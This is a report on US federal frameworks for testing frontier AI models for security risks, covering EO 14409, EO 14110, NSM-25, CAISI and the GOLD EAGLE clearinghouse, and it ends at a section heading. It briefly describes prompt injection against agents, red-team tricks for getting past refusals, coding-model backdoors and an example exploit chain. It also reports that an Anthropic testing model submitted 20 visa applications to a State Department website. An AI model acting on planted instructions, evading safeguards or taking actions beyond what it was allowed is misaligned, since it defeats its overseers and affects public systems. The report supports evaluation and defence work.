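# US federal frameworks for evaluating the security of frontier AI systems

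## What is a federal security evaluation of a frontier AI system?

In a federal security evaluation, a US government agency tests a highly capable AI model for dangers to national security. These evaluations mainly concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so a model that qualifies this year may no longer qualify next year.

Current interest in these evaluations comes mostly from computer security. Recent frontier models can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, possibly much faster than defenders can patch, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Both defenders and criminals can use this ability. On June 2, 2026, President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced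 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He directed a group of agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyberattack abilities and to design a voluntary review of the strongest models before release. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, runs unclassified tests for a wider range of dangers.

### Four meanings of "security evaluation"

Federal documents use "security" for four kinds of testing, and a good result in one tells you very little about the others.

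A capability evaluation measures what a model could do to other people, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone with modest training make a pathogen or a nerve agent. The evaluation in Trump's EO 14409 covers only cyber capability, and a model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". CAISI has a wider remit. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Nuclear weapons are a similar concern, though the page doesn't list them among its examples. Testers usually want the model without its refusals, because they can't measure how much help a model could give if it declines to help.

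In a safeguard evaluation, the tester tries to get past a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests and the filters its developer has put around it. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, can also be hijacked. An attacker plants an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent reads it during an ordinary task and carries it out as if the user had typed it. This risk matters a good deal to the government because it uses agents itself. In National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), issued three days after EO 14409, Trump told the national security agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Safeguard results are much less meaningful for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because whoever downloads it can train the refusals away.

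CAISI's duties also include looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a behavior that stays dormant until a trigger appears. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone except users at one company, and insert a flaw into theirs. A model does not have to be near the frontier to do this kind of damage. CAISI also studies foreign models to learn how capable they are and how widely they are being adopted. The purpose of an assessment is therefore not clear just from an announcement that it took place, such as the one about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

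In its last meaning, a security evaluation tests how well a company's data centers, networks and staff protect a model from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can use the model without the developer's monitoring. Trump named protection from theft by adversaries among the policies behind EO 14409, but the testing he ordered there does not cover it. NSPM-11 comes closest to ordering such a test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, Trump told the heads of several departments and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI technology. That work could include joint testing, or it could be limited to information sharing and technical support.

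These meanings are easy to confuse, partly because they can refer to threats either to a model or from it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security, and gives protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. The one benchmark in EO 14409, however, measures the threat from the model. Testing for one danger can also increase another. In the same analysis, CRS warns that federal systems become a target when they accumulate sensitive details about models. The order therefore attaches cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements to government access to covered models.

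### How the tests work

A common type of small cyber task shows the basic methods. Testers set up an isolated computer that runs a fictional shop's website. They hide a random string of characters, the "flag", in a file that only the administrator can open. They give the model a command line, the site's address, an instruction to find the flag and a limit on the number of steps.

Suppose the shop's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A capable model will notice this, enter a fragment of database code instead of a product name, and get back the administrator's password. It then logs in, finds a page for uploading pictures, uploads a program instead, and uses the program to open the file. Scoring only requires checking whether the model returned the right string.

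A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks like this one, with the same conditions and scoring for every model, so that testers can compare models. A threshold like the one in EO 14409 needs to be based on a benchmark or a similar test, or it would differ from one developer to the next.

In red teaming, people (or other models) play the attacker and look for failures that nobody listed in advance. In the shop example, a red team might try to persuade the version of the model that customers will get, refusals included, to carry out the break-in. They might claim to own the site, or split the job into pieces that each look harmless. If they succeed, they have proved that the model's safeguards have a gap, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because a more patient attacker might have found a way.

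An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers give the same task to two similar groups, one with the model and one with only ordinary tools such as web search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. If 10 of 50 volunteers find the flag in a hacking exercise without the model and 25 of 50 find it with the model, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Security officials want to know how many more people could do harm once a model is released, and uplift studies come closer to measuring this than benchmarks do, though they are slow and expensive.

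In pre-release testing, the agency tests a model before the developer gives it to partners or the public, using any of these methods. Under EO 14409, the government can get a covered model as much as 30 days ahead of the developer's "trusted partners", which are organizations that receive early access mainly to defend critical infrastructure. The timing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas it can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

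### The agencies

Several agencies share the work:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency in the Department of War, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes measurement methods and voluntary standards, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.
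- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, directs the defense of civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises on cyber policy from inside the White House.
- The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws and their patches.
- The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, works with CAISI on evaluation methods.
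- The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, deals directly with the companies.

The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that by late September 2026 Trump had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI throughout because that abbreviation is still more familiar.

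### What orders, memoranda and agreements can do

An executive order is a written instruction through which a president sets policy, usually by directing the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, but the power counts as an inherent part of the office. A presidential memorandum such as NSPM-11 does much the same job under another title. No general legal rule determines which form a president must choose, according to the same report, although the form can determine whether the text appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Both have the force of law if they rest on appropriate authority, according to an older Congressional Research Service report, *Executive Orders* (2014).

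The president runs the executive branch, so he can tell the NSA to build a benchmark within 60 days. But he needs a power from Congress or the Constitution to compel a private company such as OpenAI to submit to testing. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a power, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

Trump stayed well inside this limit in EO 14409. Section 3(c) says nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Under section 5, the work depends on money Congress has appropriated, and nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government, so a developer waiting for an answer has no claim if an agency misses a deadline.

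The criminal laws Congress has already passed on hacking and fraud bind everyone. In section 4 of EO 14409, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though the order creates no new crimes.

Export control law gave the government more power over one developer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its own staff. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis. According to the legal site Just Security, the act lets Commerce privately tell a company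 that it needs a license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce has done so fairly regularly with chip exports to China.

It is unclear whether the act covers a chatbot. A Harvard Law Review blog essay pointed out that Commerce's letter targeted the models themselves, and perhaps potential access to outputs that do not exist yet, which the department's own export bureau has said is not a "release" of technology. No court had to decide the question, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, as described in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Section 3(c) would not have blocked the controls, because it limits only what agencies may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves their powers under other laws.

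Executive orders are also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke one, and Congress can nullify the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated, Richards writes in a passage that the legal research blog beSpacific reproduces. For example, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. President Biden had signed that order, which contained some tasks similar to those in EO 14409, on October 30, 2023.

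A voluntary agreement lets the government evaluate a company's AI system without the legal authority to compel testing. Through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST gained access to major new models before and after public release, though no order had required either company to provide it. The government can ask for more when it is the customer, because it can make testing a condition of the purchase. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

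But voluntary evaluation covers only the companies that agree to it, and their promises can be loose. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary safety accord that includes independent audits. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An audit by a firm the company hires is also different from a federal evaluation.

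Officials sometimes talk as if they had more power than this. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force then announced that all AI companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) observed that they did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. The word "voluntary" can also understate the pressure on companies to take part. Arnold & Porter noted that EO 14409 does not specify the consequences of staying out of the review, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining.

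As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for government testing before release; there are only proposals. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI legislation (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

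The three proposals differ over who would do the testing. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations would do it. MONITOR would also make approval a condition of release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, although that approach is officially voluntary. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

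## How was the testing assigned before June 2026?

In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden made the first serious attempt to compel AI developers to share security test results with the government. A year later, he signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing among several agencies but let developers decline it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the memorandum in place until June 2026. Between those dates, his administration published an action plan that put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models.

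### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register (2023) defines these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data, without human labels). They have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception.

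Biden explicitly included models with safeguards in this definition, so a developer couldn't exempt a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. That seems right for a security rule. The size requirement is harder to defend, because a model with 8 billion parameters would fall outside the definition however good it was at hacking.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from any company that was developing or intended to develop a potential dual-use foundation model. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, state who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected both from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done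 to fix the problems.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming they had already done on four dangers: a model helping non-state actors with biological weapons, discovering software flaws and building exploits for them, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and copying itself.

A duty to report tests is much weaker than a duty to run them, because a company that had never tested its model for biological risks apparently had no results to report, at least until NIST's guidance arrived. The government would also rely on each company's account of its own tests. The reporting provisions gave Commerce no right to repeat those tests and no power to delay a release if the results looked bad.

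Biden did give agencies some testing work of their own. NIST had until July 26, 2024 to write red-teaming guidelines and start an effort on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. By the same date, the Department of Energy had to draw up a plan for tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, and carry it out as far as its funding allowed. Biden wanted those tools to also work on "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, presumably so they wouldn't become obsolete with the next generation of models. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its report to the president had to make recommendations on overseeing models, including requirements for safety evaluations, so mandatory testing was at least under consideration.

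### The compute threshold

Dangerous abilities are a poor trigger for a duty that starts before training, because nobody can tell how good a model is at hacking until somebody has tested it. Biden instead used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, probably because biology models tend to be much smaller than chatbots.

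A common way to estimate training compute is to count six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into computing the model's prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct the parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

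This is 28% below the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. If the developer had trained the same model on 42 trillion tokens, the total would have been about 1.01 × 10^26, and it would have had to report. The second model would probably be somewhat better than the first, but there is no reason to expect a jump in danger exactly at the threshold.

Biden also required reports from anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in about 12 days. Real training runs use much less than the full capacity, and at 40% the same work would take about 29 days. Commerce would therefore have had a list of the places where a developer could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

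Very few models came near the threshold while the order was in force. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first to cross it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. The duty could still have applied to Grok-3, because it covered planned and ongoing training, and xAI must have done much of the work on the model before the revocation.

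Outsiders can't always tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25 operations, which is well below it. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but it marks this as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. A developer can check its own computing records, but Commerce would have had to trust those records or find a way to verify them.

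A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a developer would go from a tenth of the threshold to the full threshold in about 17 months. The largest training run the group knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times the threshold. Epoch AI had earlier projected that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Biden had partly anticipated this and told Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. But updating the number would not have addressed improvements in training methods, which can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each problem, which doesn't count as training.

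In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine. Companies above the thresholds would report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models*. The proposal was not yet final in mid-November, when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, copied it as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later Trump revoked the order. The bureau had relied mainly on that order and the Defense Production Act.

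### Who tested for what under the 2024 memorandum

Biden turned to the government's own testing on October 24, 2024, in a document known as NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He made CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, the main point of contact for developers, and told it to lead voluntary unclassified testing before and after release. Other agencies were to add classified tests in their own fields. The assignments differed by risk:

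- **Cyberattacks.** CAISI ran the unclassified tests. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to become able to run rapid classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** The Department of Energy led, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads. It also had 120 days to seek to build a testing capability, and 180 days, until April 22, to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model.
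- **Biological and chemical weapons.** CAISI again ran the unclassified tests. Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI had 210 days, until May 22, to agree on a roadmap for classified ones, and Energy had until July 21 to set up a pilot project with facilities for them.
- **Autonomy.** CAISI was to test whether models could carry out malicious behavior on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. No agency had a matching classified task.

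The roadmap for biology and chemistry came later than the other classified work and was much more tentative. A secret government project to test whether AI can help design a pathogen looks a lot like a secret weapons project, so Biden told the agencies to plan safeguards against anyone mistaking the evaluations for "offensive capability development". The agencies also had to consider which classified tests were worth doing.

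Some testing had to be classified because checking a model's answer about a warhead means comparing it with the real design, which is secret. Even a list of good test questions could show an adversary which details matter. The Department of Energy's facilities therefore had to handle "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. But classification makes everyday cooperation with AI companies difficult, since most of their engineers have no security clearance and can't fix a problem that nobody is allowed to describe to them. CAISI could discuss its unclassified results with developers directly. It was also the main channel for telling a company that an agency had found its model could seriously harm public safety, and for recommending what to do.

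The Department of Energy received the most detailed instructions. Once it had a model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to complete the first evaluation. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. Bringing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and it matters because an attacker who steals a model can fine-tune it too.

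CAISI had 180 days to pursue testing of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". In the same period it had to publish guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities and checking whether safeguards work, and to develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and coding. Every agency that tested AI systems had to send CAISI the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, so on paper one civilian office would receive nearly all of them. CAISI would then report to the president at least once a year on what the tests had found, whether fixes had worked, and how good the testing methods were.

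The order required companies to report on their own tests. The memorandum was voluntary but more demanding in one respect, because the White House now wanted government specialists to test the models directly. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already made this possible.

On November 20, 2024, CAISI announced a taskforce to coordinate the work, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way to implement the memorandum. CAISI chaired the taskforce, and its first members were the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop evaluation methods together and run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises.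 Their list of subjects was slightly longer than the memorandum's and included conventional military capabilities.

### What Trump revoked and what survived

All the testing deadlines in the memorandum fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025, so it was up to his officials whether to meet them. That day, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and other actions, including Executive Order 14110 but not the memorandum. Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

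The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect reports from developers, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the order. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump directed officials to review those actions for any that might conflict with a policy of American "global AI dominance". Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind the ones that did, and could keep work that passed the review.

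The testing organization remained largely intact. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and in a presentation that month NIST (2025) described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, almost exactly the job Biden had given it in the memorandum. TRAINS also continued, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST.

The memorandum itself remained in force until June 5, 2026, more than 16 months after the end of the executive order under which Biden wrote it. Trump rescinded and replaced it, along with its associated guidance, in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A White House fact sheet called Biden's memorandum "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

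Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly and making sure it is dependable there. In it, the White House asked the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence for standard test methods within 120 days, and proposed a test range and joint red-team exercises with willing companies. But the public text contains nothing to replace the 2024 division of testing work. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, it assigns no task to CAISI, and the Secretary of Commerce is not among the officials to whom Trump addressed it.

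Agencies may still be testing for those dangers. They keep the powers that Congress gave them, and Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could contain testing assignments. But the clearest public statement of who tests for what is now a rescinded document, and EO 14409 replaced it only for cyber capability.

### The AI Action Plan

By then CAISI had different instructions. The order of January 23, 2025 called for an action plan within 180 days, and the administration published it on July 23. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of the plan is about speeding up AI development, and it calls Executive Order 14110 the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime". It also has a section on keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models.

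The reasoning there is partly that, because American companies lead, the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this view, testing an American model is useful even if its developer never misuses it and guards it perfectly, because the results give defenders some warning of what others will soon have. This is a good argument for testing in an administration that dislikes regulation, since it doesn't depend on restricting anyone. The argument is weaker if foreign developers take a different technical path or catch up before defenders can use the warning.

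The plan gave CAISI two main evaluation tasks. The first was to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The second was to lead the work on adversaries' AI systems described earlier, which included looking for "malign foreign influence" as well as backdoors and other security flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

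The plan also gave CAISI several smaller tasks. CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. It was to help NIST write guidelines for agencies that want to run their own evaluations, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. It was also to work with national security agencies and research institutions to keep a set of security evaluations up to date, an item that the AGORA text repeats under biosecurity. The plan also recommended recruiting leading AI researchers to CAISI, the Departments of Energy and Defense, and the intelligence agencies.

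All of these are "recommended policy actions", and the main evaluation tasks have no deadlines. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the section on national security evaluations but warned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. CAISI had no way to enforce its part. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* pointed out that the center cannot issue regulations, but suggested that worrying test results could eventually lead other agencies to regulate. CAISI seems to have treated the recommendations as instructions anyway. On its news page, NIST writes that Trump "tasked" the center through the plan, and the page lists later evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

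### The three instruments compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | National security memorandum (2024) | AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence data, until Commerce set other conditions | A frontier model whose developer agrees to testing | A frontier model whose developer cooperates, or an adversary's AI system |
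| **Compulsion** | Companies had to report, but the reporting duty did not make them run tests | None for companies; tasks and deadlines for agencies | None for companies; recommendations for agencies |
| **Lead agency** | Commerce for reports, NIST for guidelines, Energy for its own testing tools | CAISI for unclassified tests, NSA for classified cyber tests, Energy for nuclear tests | CAISI |
| **Risks covered** | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; evasion of human control | Cyber; the same weapons; autonomy; civil rights and privacy | Cyber; the same weapons plus explosives; backdoors, foreign influence and censorship in adversaries' AI |

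The biggest change in the risks was that the 2025 plan left out autonomy. Biden had included evasion of human control in his definition and self-replication in the reporting duty, and in the 2024 memorandum he told CAISI to test for autonomous malicious behavior. The 2025 plan supports research on controlling AI systems, but its section on national security evaluations doesn't list loss of control among the dangers to test for. CAISI could still have tested for it, because the memorandum remained in force alongside the plan for almost a year.

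Dropping the compute threshold also removed a way for the government to learn that a powerful model was coming without having access to it. The threshold was a crude measure of danger, but a company could check it with simple arithmetic before training began. A trigger based on capability is closer to what security officials care about, but someone has to test the model first, so a government without the power to demand access depends on the developer to provide the model.

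## What does Executive Order 14409 require, and which models does it cover?

EO 14409 gives tasks to federal agencies and imposes no duties on AI developers. Besides the classified test and the voluntary review, Trump ordered stronger defenses for government computer systems and a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration has since reportedly limited the review to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release.

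### Mythos and the shelved draft

The order was largely a response to Anthropic's Mythos model. Fortune (2026) described the model's cyber capabilities as unprecedented and reported that Anthropic had limited its release because hackers might use it against critical infrastructure. Limiting the release could only delay the threat, since other developers would probably build something similar and might be less careful with it. The government therefore had good reason to want early access to such models, so that defenders could fix the worst flaws before attackers exploited them.

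By early May 2026, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. ONCD was working on a different plan, under which the Pentagon would test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". Such a system would have been much stronger, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market.

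The draft that reached Trump was mild by comparison. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The legal site Lawfare considered the draft about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text.

Trump planned to sign the draft in front of AI executives on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Accounts of who persuaded him conflict. According to sources cited in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026), Trump's former AI czar David Sacks "hated" the regulation, and Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all spoke to Trump between Wednesday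 night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Another explanation, which Gizmodo attributes to Politico, is that several chief executives could not attend and were sending junior colleagues.

Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. His point about cooperation seems weak, because a voluntary framework adds little work for companies that already do most of what it involves. His worry about a mandatory system is harder to answer, since Trump can't bind a later president. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored the voluntary review, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders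 allied with Trump wrote to urge him to sign the order.

He signed a revised version on June 2, twelve days after the canceled event and without any ceremony, as Fortune (2026) reported. The lobbying firm BGR Group found two notable changes, both in section 3:

- **Access.** The maximum period fell from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14.
- **Commerce.** In the draft, agencies would have consulted the director of NIST. In the signed order they consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST. NIST already belonged to Commerce, so this mostly gives a cabinet member a formal say in work that NIST would have done anyway.

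BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger dispute over it, because Trump then signed practically the same document. Cooksey seems right about the order's structure, though cutting the access period by two thirds is a real concession.

### The deadlines

The order sets deadlines for eight tasks. Agencies had until July 2 to finish the 30-day tasks and until August 1 to finish the 60-day tasks.

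| Task | Who leads | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize cyber defense of national security systems, 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | Outsiders can't easily check |
| Prioritize cyber defense of military systems, 2(b) | Secretary of War | July 2 | Outsiders can't easily check |
| Issue directives and guidance on civilian cyber defense, 2(c) | CISA | July 2 | CISA issued a directive on June 10 |
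| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws, 2(d) | Treasury | July 2 | White House announced it on July 14, already in operation |
| Look for grant money for AI flaw detection, 2(e) | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | Order requires no public report |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | Order requires no public report |
| Build the classified benchmark and set the threshold, 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA; NSA Director decides | August 1 | Classified |
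| Design the voluntary framework, 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Complete on time, according to a White House official; unpublished |

### Section 2: cyber defense and the clearinghouse

Eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which civilian federal agencies must follow. It requires them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones, according to CISA (2026). Agencies must fix the most serious flaws within three days and have 180 days to adapt to the directive, until about December 7, 2026, as Executive Gov reported. If AI models are going to find flaws by the thousand, agencies need a way to decide which to fix first. CISA had probably been preparing the directive for a while, since it also revises two older ones.

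Trump directed CISA to go beyond patching and help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defense, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This was due on July 2, a month before the deadline for the threshold, so there may not have been any covered models to offer yet. The security research firm IANS, in *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), said CISA was moving fast on access to AI tools but warned that it had lost staff and expertise and might struggle to run effective programs.

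The clearinghouse is the most visible product of section 2. Without one, five companies using the same AI model to scan the same open-source software may all find the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain the software would then get five reports of it, probably mixed in with false alarms from other scans. A clearinghouse can divide up the scanning so that companies don't repeat each other's work. It can then check that a reported flaw is real, judge how urgent it is, and get the patch to the organizations that need it most.

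Distributing the patch can be the slowest part, because many companies don't know which open-source components are in the products they use. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a common logging tool. CISA and the industry needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the administration announced its clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, 2026. That was 12 days after the deadline, but the White House (2026) said in the announcement that GOLD EAGLE was already receiving and ranking flaws, so the Treasury may well have formed it on time. Officials told CyberScoop that they would use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws. They had also built a platform for outside reports with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie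 Mellon University. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that helps spot duplicates and check whether flaws are real, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

GOLD EAGLE can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not explained at launch how it would protect sensitive data or who would run the daily work, although CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage the program. Data protection matters because a list of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be valuable to attackers. Funding is also uncertain, since the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for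 fiscal year 2027.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first. That may be the clearinghouse's most useful role, because AI models have made flaws much easier to find, but someone still has to test each patch and install it on machines that hospitals and utilities can't easily switch off.

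### Section 3: who sets the threshold

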